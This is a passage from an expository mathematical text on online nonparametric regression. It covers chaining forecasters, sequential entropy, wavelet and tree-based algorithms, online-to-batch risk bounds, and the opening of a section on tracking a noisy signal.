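The first term is the rule's gain from leaning towards the more frequent outcome, and the second is its penalty for not forecasting 0. When s is below 1/2, the factor K^(1/2−s) grows with K, so Reality should never repeat a signal. When s is above 1/2, that factor shrinks, and the best K is of order N^(1/(2s+1)), as is the whole expression. For s = 1 and N = 10,000, playing 25 signals 400 times each forces an expected regret of about 11.9. For s above 1, the same argument works with smooth bumps in place of straight lines.

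### Chaining

The single-net method does not reach these rates because it treats every rule in the net as unrelated to the others. Suppose that 2^100 rules with values in [−1, 1] all lie within 0.01 of a central rule, with N = 10,000 and Y = 1. Predictor has three options.

- Ignore the differences and follow the central rule. The regret is at most 0.04 per round, or 400.
- Mix the 2^100 rules with the aggregating algorithm. The regret is at most 2 ln 2^100, or 139, a bound that would be the same if the rules were far apart.
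- Use the exponentiated gradient algorithm, which gives each rule a weight that depends on the slope of the loss in that rule's direction. Its regret bound is G√(2N ln M), where M is the number of rules and G is the largest slope. Here G is at most 0.04, so the bound is 47.

The last bound is proportional to the distance between the rules, so choosing among many rules that hardly differ adds little regret. Mixing is better for rules that are far apart, because its bound doesn't grow with N. Chaining, which Richard Dudley introduced in 1967 to bound the maximum of a random process, combines the two.

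Gaillard and Gerchinovitz turned it into an explicit forecaster with two layers. Let 𝒩(ε) be the number of rules in the smallest ε-net of the class, and choose a coarse scale δ. Every rule D is the sum of a nearby rule in the δ-net and a series of corrections. The first correction leads from that nearby rule to D's neighbour in the δ/2-net, the second leads from there to D's neighbour in the δ/4-net, and so on. The correction at level k is at most 3δ/2^k.

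1. For each rule in the δ-net, a separate sub-forecaster starts from that rule and learns which corrections to add. It runs the exponentiated gradient algorithm on all levels at once.
2. The aggregating algorithm, or a close relative of it, mixes the sub-forecasters.

The second layer costs a constant times ln 𝒩(δ). Level k of the first layer costs about (δ/2^k)√(N ln 𝒩(δ/2^k)), since the slopes are proportional to the size of the corrections. Adding up the levels gives an integral, and the total regret is at most

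Y² (5 + 50 ln 𝒩(δ)) + 120 Y √N ∫ √(ln 𝒩(ε)) dε,

where ε runs from 0 to δ/2.

If ln 𝒩(ε) grows as (1/ε)^γ with γ below 2, the first part is of order δ^(−γ) and the second is of order √N δ^(1−γ/2). They balance at δ = N^(−1/(γ+2)), which makes the regret of order N^(γ/(γ+2)). With γ = m/s, this is the best possible rate, N^(m/(2s+m)). A single net gives a larger regret bound, of order N^(γ/(γ+1)). For Lipschitz rules and N = 10,000, chaining needs a coarse net of width about 0.05. The single-net method needs a width of about 0.01, and that finer net contains vastly more rules.

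If γ is above 2, the integral diverges at 0. Predictor then stops the corrections at a finest scale ρ and accepts an extra loss of order ρN. The best choice is ρ = N^(−1/γ), which gives regret of order N^(1−1/γ). This equals N^(1−s/m), since γ = m/s.

The constants in this bound are large. For Lipschitz rules with Y = 1, inserting the size of the zigzag nets gives about 167 N^(1/3), compared with 4.7√N for the best single net. Chaining therefore has the smaller bound only after about two billion rounds. Gaillard and Gerchinovitz remark that truncating the intermediate forecasts would reduce the constants 50 and 120 to 8 and 48. Chaining would then have the smaller bound after about 1.3 million rounds.

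### The term that the earlier proofs dropped

Rakhlin and Sridharan reached the same rates a year earlier by a different method, and that method explains why smoothness m/2 is the dividing line. They first use the minimax theorem of game theory to exchange the order of the players' moves, so that Reality announces the probability distribution of each outcome before Predictor forecasts. Predictor's best reply is then the mean of that distribution. V_N therefore equals the largest expected regret, over all random processes, of a forecaster who knows the process and always announces the conditional expectation. In the coin example, this forecaster always announces 0 and still has an expected regret of at least 975.

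Such a forecaster has regret only because the best rule is chosen after the outcomes. Its regret against D is

Σ 2(y_n − μ_n)(D(x_n) − μ_n) − Σ (D(x_n) − μ_n)².

The proof for defensive forecasting starts from the same identity but drops the second sum. Suppose there are M rules and each differs from the forecasts by d on every round, with Y = 1. The first sum fluctuates around zero, and its largest value over the M rules is at most about 2d√(2N ln M) on average. The second sum equals d²N. Subtracting it from the bound on the first leaves at most 2 ln M for any d, which happens to match the aggregating algorithm's bound for M rules. Without the second sum, the bound would grow as √N.

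In a large class, the number of rules depends on the scale d at which we distinguish them. At scale d the fluctuations are of order d√(N d^(−γ)), or √N d^(1−γ/2). When γ is below 2, the fluctuations are largest at large scales, where the quadratic term cancels them. When γ is above 2, they are largest at the smallest scales, where the quadratic term is too small to cancel them. Defensive forecasting therefore loses nothing on rough rules by dropping the quadratic term. According to Rakhlin and Sridharan, replacing the squared loss with a linear approximation is enough to reach the optimal rate for γ above 2.

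### Sequential entropy

Metric entropy compares rules at every possible signal, although a game of N rounds involves only N signals. When examples are independent, statisticians need only compare rules on the sample. In the prediction game, the signals may depend on earlier outcomes, so there is no fixed sample. Rakhlin and Sridharan replace the sample with a binary tree, using a definition they had developed with Ambuj Tewari.

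A signal tree of depth N has x_1 at its root. Each node has two branches, one for each value of a sign, and the next signal depends on the branch. A path through the tree is a sequence of N signs. A β-cover is a collection of trees of the same shape, with numbers at the nodes, that meets the following condition. For every rule D and every path, some tree in the collection has numbers along that path within root-mean-square distance β of the values of D. The choice of tree may depend on the path as well as the rule. The sequential entropy at scale β is the logarithm of the size of the smallest β-cover, for the signal tree that makes this size largest.

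An ε-net always provides such a cover, so the sequential entropy is at most the metric entropy. It can be much smaller, and may be finite when the metric entropy is infinite. Rakhlin and Sridharan's upper bounds depend only on the sequential entropy, while those of Gaillard and Gerchinovitz use metric entropy. For Hölder classes, the two entropies have the same order of magnitude.

The threshold game from the first section shows what sequential entropy measures. Its possible signals form a tree in which each sequence of outcomes leads towards a different threshold, whose rule matches every outcome on that path. A tree of numbers can have the right sign at every node along only one path, because the sign at each node determines the next branch. Covering the threshold rules at a fine scale therefore takes 2^N trees, and even at β = 0.3 the entropy is more than N/2 bits. If Reality had to fix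 the N signals in advance, the threshold rules could produce only N + 1 different sequences of forecasts on them.

*Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (2025) studies the cases in between. Threshold rules are functions of bounded variation, which means that their total rise and fall is finite. No strategy can make the average regret against this class tend to 0 in the worst case, but the paper shows that Predictor can compete with the class if the signals are predictable. If a second algorithm forecasts the signals with about N^a errors, the regret is of order N^((1+a)/2), up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret tends to 0 when a is below 1.

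Rakhlin and Sridharan's lower bound for rough classes generalises the coin argument. Suppose that a signal tree has a reference value at each node and that, for every path, some rule lies at least β/2 above the reference value wherever the sign is positive and at least β/2 below it wherever the sign is negative. Then, if the outcomes can be somewhat larger than the values of the rules, Reality can force a total regret of at least βN. In the coin example, every node in round n has the signal n/N, all the reference values are 0, and β = N^(−s). For γ below 2, Rakhlin and Sridharan prove a matching lower bound only for a slightly modified class, but for Hölder classes the repeated coin tosses give a matching bound without the modification.

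### Algorithms that are fast enough to run

Rakhlin and Sridharan also derive a forecaster from their proof. In each round, it calculates a bound 𝓡 on the final regret for each of the two outcomes Y and −Y, as if coin tosses decided the rest of the game. It then forecasts (𝓡(Y) − 𝓡(−Y))/(4Y), truncated if necessary. This formula has the same form as the aggregating algorithm's. The forecaster attains the best possible rates, but calculating 𝓡 requires maximising over all trees of future signals. Replacing 𝓡 with a simpler upper bound can make the calculation easy. For linear rules, one such bound gives the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster.

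The general chaining forecaster is no more practical, because its number of weights grows exponentially. But for Lipschitz rules on [0, 1], Gaillard and Gerchinovitz found a version that a computer can run. They divide the interval into about N^(1/3) cells and run a separate forecaster on each. Each forecaster starts from a grid of constant forecasts and corrects them with further constants on halves, quarters and smaller parts of its cell. A signal falls into only one part at each level, so each round changes only about N^(1/3) log N weights, a few hundred when N = 10,000. The total regret is of order N^(1/3) log N.

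They claim that the method extends to Lipschitz rules of m variables with regret N^(m/(m+2)), but the coin argument rules this out for m above 2. For smoother functions of one variable, they use polynomials instead of constants and come within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate. Predictor has to know the degree of smoothness s. The bound on computing time is also discouraging, since it grows faster than N^4.8 for s = 2.

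Kernel methods are simpler. Zadorozhnyi, Gaillard and colleagues showed in 2021 that a variant of kernel ridge regression has regret of order N^(m/(2s+m)+ε) on Sobolev classes with p ≥ 2 and s > m/2, for any ε > 0. When s is below m/2, the exponent has the excess noted in the previous section, which disappears as p grows. Predictor needs to know s and p to choose the kernel and the amount of regularisation. A standard implementation takes about n² operations in round n, because it updates a matrix with one row for each earlier signal.

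### Learning the smoothness from the data

Predictor rarely knows how smooth the best rule will be. *Minimax-optimal and Locally-adaptive Online Nonparametric Regression* (Liautaud, Gaillard and Wintenberger, 2024) removes the need to know this for s up to 1. The basic forecaster is a tree of nested cells. For m = 1, the root is the whole interval, its children are the two halves, and the division continues until the cells have width 1/N. Every cell holds one number, initially 0, and the forecast is the sum of the numbers in all the cells that contain the current signal. After each outcome, a gradient step changes only the numbers in those cells, about 14 per round when N = 10,000.

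The gradient steps must be "parameter-free", meaning they have no step size to tune and their regret against a constant c is of order |c|√T, where T is the number of signals that fall into the cell. The rest of the proof consists of adding up these regrets.

- Level k has 2^k cells. If the signals are evenly spread, each cell receives N/2^k of them.
- A rule with Hölder constant L varies by at most about L·2^(−sk) within such a cell, so the correction that the cell needs is of that size.
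- Level k therefore contributes about 2^k · L·2^(−sk) · √(N/2^k), which equals L√N · 2^(k(1/2−s)).

When s is above 1/2, the contributions shrink as the levels get finer, and their sum is of order √N. When s is below 1/2, the finest level dominates, and the sum is of order N^(1−s). The forecaster never uses s or L. The calculation contains the same factor as the lower bound from repeated coin tosses, with 2^k in place of K.

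This is the best possible rate for rough rules, and also for smoother ones if the loss function is only assumed to be convex. The squared loss allows N^(1/(2s+1)) when s is above 1/2. To reach it, Liautaud and colleagues start a family of trees in every cell, each from a different constant, and combine them with exponential weights. As in chaining, they use weights to choose among rules that are far apart and gradient steps to make small corrections. The computation per round rises to about √N (log N)².

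The combined forecaster also adapts to rules that are rougher in some places than in others. Its bound depends on the average of the local Hölder constants, weighted by cell size. For example, if a rule has Lipschitz constant 8 on one eighth of the interval and is constant elsewhere, the average is 1 instead of 8. The bound for Lipschitz rules grows as L^(2/3)N^(1/3), so using the average makes it 4 times smaller.

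Sums of constants on cells cannot take advantage of smoothness above 1. Liautaud and colleagues replace the constants with wavelets in their 2025 work on Besov spaces. The wavelet algorithm from the previous section, which needs little computation, has regret of order √N when s is above m/2. A second algorithm runs many copies that start at different scales and with different coarse coefficients. For the squared loss, it attains the best possible rate on every Besov space with s above m/p, up to logarithmic factors. The user supplies upper limits on s and on the absolute values of the competing rules.

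| Algorithm | What Predictor must know about the rules | Regret for m = 1 and s above 1/2 | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining on halved cells | That they are Lipschitz (s = 1) | N^(1/3) log N | N^(1/3) log N |
| Kernel ridge regression | s and p | N^(1/(2s+1)+ε) | n² in round n |
| One tree of cells | Nothing | √N, for s up to 1 | log N |
| Weighted trees of cells | A bound on their values | N^(1/(2s+1)), for s up to 1 | √N (log N)² |
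| One wavelet expansion | An upper limit for s | √N | log N |
| Weighted wavelet expansions | An upper limit for s and a bound on their values | N^(1/(2s+1)) up to logarithms | A large power of N |

The last entry reflects the number of copies. The algorithm tries every combination of starting values, spaced 1/√N apart, for the coarse wavelets that overlap a cell. With λ such wavelets, it needs roughly N^(λ/2) copies. Smoother wavelets are wider, so λ increases with the upper limit for s. λ also grows exponentially with the dimension, which Liautaud and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation shared by wavelet methods.

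The wavelet algorithm adapts to local smoothness as well as to local Hölder constants. One example is the function x^s on [0, 1] with s between 1 and 2, which has a second derivative everywhere except at 0. For s = 1.5, a method that relies on the smoothness of the whole function has regret of order N^0.25. Splitting the interval at a suitable point near 0, and using the higher smoothness to the right of it, reduces the exponent to about 0.21 if the signals are evenly spread. Halving the interval repeatedly towards 0 reduces the exponent further, to 0.2, because the contributions of successive pieces shrink geometrically. This is the same exponent as for a function with a bounded second derivative. The algorithm doesn't have to find this partition, because its bound holds for all partitions into nested halves at once.

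*High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (2026) applies on-line wavelet algorithms to random data. It proves risk bounds that hold with high probability and adapt to an unknown noise level.

### Where the rates do not apply

All these results assume that s is above m/p. Liautaud and colleagues leave less regular functions to future work. Any such extension will have to restrict the signals. If s is below m/p, narrow spikes have norms close to 0, so for any N distinct signals a rule of arbitrarily small norm can match every outcome, and Reality can force a regret of N by choosing the outcomes with coin tosses. Knowing the signals in advance would not help Predictor here, although it does help in the case of bounded variation.

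The best possible rate is also not fully known for sequences that some rule fits well. If a rule in the class fits all the outcomes exactly and s is above m/2, Rakhlin and Sridharan prove a regret bound of order log N. For rougher rules, they prove a bound of order N^(1−s/(m−s)), up to a logarithm, and conjecture N^(1−2s/m). With m = 1 and s = 1/4, the proved bound is N^0.67 and the conjectured one is N^0.5, compared with N^0.75 when no rule needs to fit. The conjectured rate would be the best possible, because Reality can toss a coin at each signal n/N to choose between the outcomes ½N^(−s) and −½N^(−s). A rule of Hölder norm 1 then fits the outcomes perfectly, while Predictor's expected loss is at least ¼N^(1−2s).

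## From regret to expected error when the examples are independent draws

When Reality tosses a fair coin for every outcome, every strategy has a large expected regret, because we choose the competing rule after the tosses. If the examples are random, we can instead ask how well a rule learned from them will forecast new examples.

### The best rule in hindsight and the rule of least risk

Suppose that the pairs (x_n, y_n) are independent draws from one probability distribution, which Predictor does not know. The risk of a rule D is its expected squared error on a fresh draw, risk(D) = E(y − D(x))². Let f*(x) be the true conditional expectation of the outcome given the signal x. Then

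risk(D) = risk(f*) + E(D(x) − f*(x))².

No rule has a smaller risk than f*, and the rule in a class with the smallest risk is the one closest to f* in mean square.

If we fix a rule before seeing the data, its average loss over many rounds is close to its risk, by the law of large numbers, so it makes little difference whether we compare Predictor with the rule's loss on the sequence or with its risk. The choice makes a large difference for "the best rule in the class", because the best rule in hindsight depends on the sequence, while the rule of least risk depends only on the distribution.

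In the coin game with N = 10,000, Y = 1 and smoothness 1/4, the rule we built after the tosses forecasts 0.05 or −0.05 at each signal, always with the right sign. It loses 0.9025 per round, so a Predictor who always forecasts 0 has a regret of 975 against it. But on a new toss at one of the same signals, the fitted rule has an expected loss of 1.0025, slightly worse than forecasting 0. The rule with the least risk is the constant 0, and this Predictor's regret against it is zero.

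The best rule in hindsight never has a larger loss on the sequence than the rule with the least risk. A regret bound that holds for every rule in the class therefore applies to both, but it may be much looser than necessary for the rule with the least risk.

### Hoeffding's inequality for martingales

To turn losses on a sequence into risks, we need to know how far a random average can stray from its expectation. Let Z_1, …, Z_N be random variables that have mean zero given the past, and suppose that, given the past, each lies in an interval of length L. The running totals of such variables form a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of the Z_n exceeds ε with probability at most

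exp(−2ε²N/L²).

The variables need not be independent. For example, a gambler who stakes at most 1 on each of 10,000 fair coin tosses can choose each stake based on all earlier tosses. Here L = 2, and the probability of winning more than 300 in total is at most 0.011, however the gambler chooses the stakes.

Predictor's losses have the same structure. The forecast in round n depends on all the earlier examples, so the losses are not independent, but the example in round n is a fresh draw, independent of everything before it.

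### Averaging the successive rules

After n − 1 examples, Predictor's strategy would give some forecast for every possible signal x. Call this forecast F_n(x). Each F_n is a prediction rule, and one pass through N examples produces N of them. Their average is

F̄_N(x) = (F_1(x) + … + F_N(x))/N.

*On the Generalization Ability of On-Line Learning Algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, 2001) showed that a regret bound for any on-line algorithm leads to a bound on risk, and Vovk applied this method to the kernel strategy. Let D be a rule in the RKHS with values in [−Y, Y], and let δ be the probability of failure we are willing to accept. The proof has four steps.

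1. The squared loss is convex, so the risk of F̄_N is at most the average of the risks of F_1, …, F_N.
2. Given the first n − 1 examples, F_n is fixed, and its loss on example n has expectation risk(F_n). Losses lie between 0 and 4Y², so Hoeffding's inequality applies with L = 4Y². With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the average risk exceeds Predictor's average loss by at most ε = 2Y²√(2 ln(2/δ))/√N.
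3. By the regret bound, Predictor's average loss exceeds that of D by at most 2Y√(c² + 1)(‖D‖ + Y)/√N, with certainty.
4. By Hoeffding's inequality again, the average loss of D exceeds its risk by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

Adding up the errors shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk(F̄_N) ≤ risk(D) + (2Y/√N) (√(c² + 1)(‖D‖ + Y) + 2Y√(2 ln(2/δ))).

The fourth step works for the rule of least risk but would fail for the best rule in hindsight, because that rule depends on the examples. If we bound the expected risk of F̄_N instead, steps 2 and 4 become equalities between expectations, and the term with δ disappears.

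In the two-round kernel example from the section on Hilbert spaces, the first three rules forecast 0, 0.72 and almost 0 at the signal 0, so the averaged rule forecasts about 0.24. At the signal 1, they forecast 0, 0.53 and −0.49, and the averaged rule forecasts about 0.01. The averaged rule changes more slowly than the latest rule because it includes the early rules, which were based on little data.

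Averaging also makes each forecast take more computation. With the kernel strategy, one forecast by F̄_N requires computing N kernel values and solving N cubic equations. Picking one of the N rules at random takes less computation and satisfies the same bound on expected risk. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms*, proved sharper bounds for a single rule selected from the sequence.

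### How many examples the bound requires

For the Sobolev space H¹([0, 1]) with Y = 1, a rule D of norm 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the regret contributes 6.1/√N to the bound on the excess risk, and the two uses of Hoeffding's inequality contribute 10.9/√N. The total is about 17/√N. Always forecasting 0 already guarantees an excess risk of at most 1, and the bound improves on this only after about 290 examples. It falls below 0.1 only after about 29,000.

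Almost two thirds of the bound therefore comes from requiring 95 per cent confidence. The expected excess risk is at most 6.1/√N, so 3,700 examples are enough to bring this bound down to 0.1. For the kernel strategy, the sharper constant of 3.2 in place of 6.1 lowers the number of examples needed at 95 per cent confidence from 29,000 to about 20,000. With the constant 6.1, raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent increases the number only from 29,000 to about 47,000, because δ enters the bound through the square root of a logarithm.

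The regret term grows with the norm of the rule D, while the confidence term does not depend on D. In this example, the regret term is larger when the norm of D is above about 2.6.

Vovk used the same four steps for the rougher rules in Banach spaces. The regret term shrinks as N^(−1/p) and the confidence term still shrinks as N^(−1/2), so for p above 2 the regret term eventually becomes the larger of the two. For example, in the space of rules on the positive integers with p = 4, even with the better constant from the shorter argument, the regret term for a rule of norm 1 is 0.67 after 10,000 examples, while the confidence term is 0.11.

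### Universal consistency without continuity

In 1977, Stone proved that some statistical methods are universally consistent. They learn the true conditional expectation from independent examples with any distribution, provided the outcomes have a finite mean absolute value. One such method, described in *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (1994), averages the outcomes of the k earlier signals nearest to the current one, where k grows with the number of examples n but k/n tends to 0. *Strongly-Consistent Nonparametric Forecasting and Regression for Stationary Ergodic Sequences* (2007) calls a method weakly universally consistent if its error tends to 0 in probability for every distribution whose outcomes have a finite mean square.

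For outcomes in a known interval [−Y, Y], this property follows from the regret bound. The conditional expectation f* may be discontinuous everywhere, but Luzin's theorem in measure theory provides a compact set A of signals that has probability at least 1 − ε and on which f* is continuous. A universal RKHS contains a rule D with values in [−Y, Y] that is within ε of f* on A. Outside A the two differ by at most 2Y, so

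risk(D) ≤ risk(f*) + ε² + 4Y²ε.

As N grows, the excess risk of F̄_N over D shrinks to zero or below, and ε can be as small as we like. This convergence holds with probability one. If we set δ = 1/N² for each N, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many failures occur. The confidence term still tends to 0 with this choice of δ.

The prediction game required continuous rules because Reality could steer the signals towards the jump of a threshold rule. This cannot happen when the signals are independent draws. Suppose that the signals are uniform on [0, 1] and the outcome is −1 below 1/2 and 1 from 1/2 onwards. A continuous ramp of width w around 1/2 has risk w/3, since only signals on the ramp cause any loss, and its H¹ norm is about 2/√w. With a million examples, the best width is about 0.044, and the bound then guarantees a risk of at most 0.058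 with 95 per cent confidence.

Vovk cites a similar remark by Thomas Cover, who noted in his discussion of Stone's paper that continuity holds automatically with high probability. Like its on-line counterpart, universal consistency gives no rate of convergence, because how small the set outside A can be for a given norm of D depends on the distribution, which Predictor does not know.

### Rates when the class contains the true expectation

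Statisticians usually assume that the data are well-specified, meaning that f* belongs to the benchmark class. Under this assumption, if the class consists of functions of smoothness s on an m-dimensional box, with a fixed limit on their norms, the best possible risk in excess of risk(f*) is of order N^(−2s/(2s+m)) for every s. The table compares this rate with the one the conversion gives for m = 1. Each entry is the exponent a in the rate N^(−a) for the expected excess risk, ignoring logarithms and arbitrarily small losses in the exponent.

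| Smoothness s | Best possible on well-specified data | From the best possible regret bound | From defensive forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When s is at least m/2, an optimal on-line strategy learns from well-specified random data as fast as any statistical method, up to those small factors. When s is below m/2, the worst-case guarantee is weaker. At s = 1/4, the statistical rate N^(−1/3) reaches 0.01 after about a million examples, while the worst-case rate N^(−1/4) needs about 100 million, ignoring constants.

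The mixture of a single ε-net, which was never optimal in the adversarial game, explains why well-specified data are easier. Let D_ε be the rule in the net that is closest to f*. The aggregating algorithm has a regret of at most 2Y² ln 2 · H_ε against it, where H_ε is the metric entropy. After averaging, the expected excess risk over f* is therefore at most

ε² + 2Y² ln 2 · H_ε/N.

The first term was 4Yε in the adversarial game, but here it is quadratic in ε because risk(D_ε) − risk(f*) is the mean squared distance between D_ε and f*. Predictor can therefore use a much coarser net. For Lipschitz rules on [0, 1] with Y = 1 and N = 10,000, zigzags with 24 steps give an expected excess risk of at most 0.0057, whereas the adversarial guarantee, with 170 steps, was 0.048 per round. If H_ε grows as (1/ε)^γ, the best ε is of order N^(−1/(2+γ)), and the excess risk is of order N^(−2/(2+γ)). With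 γ = m/s, this is the well-specified rate for every s.

The argument gives a weaker bound if f* lies outside the class. If the best rule in the class is at a root-mean-square distance Δ from f*, then a rule ε away from it can have excess risk 2Δε + ε². For a fixed Δ, the linear term dominates when ε is small, so the single net again gives the rate N^(−1/(γ+1)).

In *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013) constructed a method that avoids this loss. It divides the sample into three parts.

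1. It uses the first part to build an ε-net and to divide the class into cells, each containing the rules closest to one member of the net.
2. In each cell, it finds the rule that best fits the second part.
3. It uses the third part to mix these rules.

The idea comes from a two-level method for individual sequences by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. The chaining forecaster of Gaillard and Gerchinovitz has a similar structure.

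For γ below 2, the method attains the rate N^(−2/(2+γ)) whether or not the class contains f*. For γ above 2, which means s below m/2, it attains N^(−2/(2+γ)) when the class contains f* and N^(−1/γ) in general. When Δ² lies between these two rates, the excess risk is of order Δ². For example, with γ = 4 and N = 1,000,000, the bound is, up to constants, 0.01 if Δ² is below 0.01, Δ² if it is between 0.01 and 0.032, and 0.032 if Δ² is larger. The method uses the same ε in every case, so it does not require knowing Δ.

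It is less clear whether misspecified data are always harder when γ exceeds 2. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that the excess risk of any method can be of order N^(−1/(γ−1)), which is slower than the well-specified rate only if γ is above 4. At s = 1/4 and m = 1, where γ is exactly 4, their lower bound is N^(−1/3) and the upper bound is N^(−1/4). They raise the lower bound to N^(−1/γ) for methods that must return a rule from the class, but leave the general case open. The gap between 1/4 and 1/3 in the table is therefore between worst-case regret and well-specified risk, and it does not prove that misspecified random data are as hard as adversarial data.

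### Fast rates with high confidence

The fast rates above are bounds on expected risk. A bound that holds with high probability also includes the conversion's confidence term, which shrinks only as 1/√N and so cancels the benefit of a small regret. For 100 rules and Y = 1, the aggregating algorithm guarantees an expected excess risk of at most 9.2/N, which is below 0.01 after 921 examples. To guarantee an excess risk below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, the conversion needs about 1.2 million examples.

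Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper one cannot fix this for the standard method. In *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, Van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023) cite a result of Jean-Yves Audibert about exponential weights, the family that includes the aggregating algorithm. After conversion, the excess risk of exponential weights is of order 1/N on average, but it can exceed a constant multiple of 1/√N with a probability that does not vanish as N grows.

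A nearly fair coin illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the list contains the constant forecasts 1 and −1, and each of 10,000 outcomes is 1 with probability 0.505 and −1 otherwise. The two rules have risks of 1.98 and 2.02. A lead of only three outcomes gives the leading rule about 400 times the weight of the other, so Predictor's forecast is nearly always close to the leading rule's. In some runs, −1 leads almost from the start. The averaged rule is then close to −1, and its excess risk is close to 0.04, almost 300 times the bound of 0.00014 on the expected value. The expected excess risk is still small because in many other runs the lead switches between the two rules. The averaged rule then lies between 1 and −1, where the risk can be as low as 1, far below that of either constant rule.

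This compensation also invalidates a common way to increase confidence, which is to repeat the method on several independent samples and keep the best result. That technique requires that the excess risk never be negative. According to van der Hoeven and colleagues, a published conversion for logistic regression overlooked this requirement.

Their remedy is to have the algorithm learn from the loss of the midpoint between each rule's forecast and Predictor's, instead of the loss of the rule's own forecast. In the coin example, suppose Predictor's forecast has drifted to −1. The midpoint for the rule −1 is −1, which loses about 2 per round, while the midpoint for the rule 1 is 0, which loses 1. The rule 1 therefore gains weight, and Predictor's forecast moves back towards the middle.

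For squared loss, the calculation behind this is short. If a is Predictor's forecast and b is the rule's, then

((a + b)/2 − y)² = ½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² − ¼(a − b)².

Rearranging and summing over the rounds shows that Predictor's ordinary regret equals twice its regret against the midpoints minus ½ Σ(a_n − b_n)². The two losses in a round differ by at most 4Y|a_n − b_n|, so the random fluctuations over the whole game are typically no larger than 4Y√(Σ(a_n − b_n)²), which is never more than ½ Σ(a_n − b_n)² + 8Y². The subtracted sum cancels the first of these two terms, so the fluctuations typically add no more than the constant 8Y² to the bound.

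The general theorem covers all losses with enough curvature. For squared loss and a list of M rules, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk of the averaged rule over the best rule in the list is at most

(16Y² ln M + 64Y² ln(1/δ))/N.

With 100 rules, Y = 1 and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 265/N. It falls below 0.01 after about 27,000 examples, compared with 1.2 million for the ordinary conversion.

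Earlier fast conversions mostly covered algorithms that always forecast with a rule from the benchmark class. For example, *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) turns logarithmic regret into a high-probability bound of order (log n)/n, where n is the number of examples. Perdomo and Recht similarly convert a defensive forecasting algorithm and obtain an excess error of order 1/n for squared loss.

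None of these conversions removes the gap for rough functions. If s is below m/2, no worst-case bound on average regret can shrink faster than N^(−s/m), so a proof that uses such a bound cannot reach the well-specified rate. *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* avoids this limit by bounding the difference, in each round, between the current rule's expected loss, given the past, and the expected loss of the true function f*. Because f* is fixed before the data are drawn, the algorithm does not have to compete with rules that match the noise by luck. The resulting excess risk is of order N^(−2s/(2s+m)) with high probability for every s above m/p, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the exponent of the Besov space.

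The outcomes no longer have to be bounded, although very large noise must be exponentially rare. The algorithm limits the size of each gradient so that a few extreme outcomes do not distort the wavelet coefficients. The right limit is not known in advance, so the algorithm runs copies with about √N different limits and mixes them. The bound also improves when the noise is small. For s = m = 1, its main term is proportional to the two-thirds power of the noise variance, so halving the variance reduces that term by 37 per cent. The user must still supply an upper bound on the Besov norm of f*.

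### Giving less weight to the early rules

Equal weights have another drawback when the regret is logarithmic. Suppose the nth rule has an excess risk of m/n, a typical rate for linear rules with m coefficients. Averaging these values over n = 1, …, N gives about (m ln N)/N, although the last rule has an excess risk of only m/N. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) notes an extra logarithm of this kind in its bound and cites a proof that the logarithm is unnecessary.

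Averaging only the second half of the rules removes the factor ln N. In the same example, the average becomes (2m ln 2)/N, which is between six and seven times smaller for N = 10,000. Van der Hoeven and colleagues use this method to estimate a distribution on d possible values with an error of order d/N, where conventional on-line algorithms achieve at best (d log N)/N.

Discarding the first half is risky if the rules do not improve steadily. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2026) chooses the weights from the data so that the expected risk is never higher than that of picking one of the N rules at random. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the method tests each rule from the first half on one example from the second half that was not used to produce it. Each rule then succeeds independently with probability 1 minus its observed loss, and the method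 chooses at random among the rules that succeed, or among all of them if none does. A rule's weight is its probability of being chosen.

If many candidate rules are split equally between risk 0.6 and risk 0.2, a uniform random choice has an expected risk of 0.4, and this method reduces it to about 0.33. The final rule comes from the first half only half of the time, so the overall gain is half as large. The theorem's guarantee is relative to a random choice. With a convex loss such as squared error, the plain average F̄_N is already at least as good as a random choice, and the theorem does not show whether the new weights do better than this average.

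The extra use of the second half is necessary. Bhaskara and colleagues show that if the weights depend only on the losses from the original pass, and later rules can depend on those losses in any way, then any departure from equal weights does worse than a uniform choice in some case. They also prove that, even with independent tests, no method can always do at least as well as both of two different fixed weightings. For example, no method can always match both a random choice among all the rules and a random choice among the last half.

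## Tracking a signal observed through noise

In a filtering problem, an observer measures a changing quantity with random errors. The measurements are ordered in time, unlike independent draws. For example, a navigator wants to know a ship's true position and has little interest in predicting the next inaccurate reading.

Vovk models the quantity as a function Θ on [0, 1] and lets Predictor observe it at the times n/N, for n = 1, …, N. Write θ_n for Θ(n/N). The outcome in round n is

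y_n = θ_n + ξ_n,

where the noise ξ_n has mean zero given everything that happened before it, including the choice of θ_n. Both θ_n and y_n lie in [−Y, Y]. Engineers call Θ the signal. In the prediction game, however, x_n is just the time n/N, and Θ is one of the prediction rules. Predictor's forecast μ_n, which depends on y_1, …, y_{n−1}, serves as an estimate of θ_n.

### From regret to tracking error

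Regret measures forecasts against the noisy outcomes, but here we want to measure them against the true values. Since y_n − μ_n = ξ_n − (μ_n − θ_n), squaring and rearranging gives

(μ_n − θ_n)² = (y_n − μ_n)² − (y_n − θ_n)² + 2ξ_n(μ_n − θ_n).

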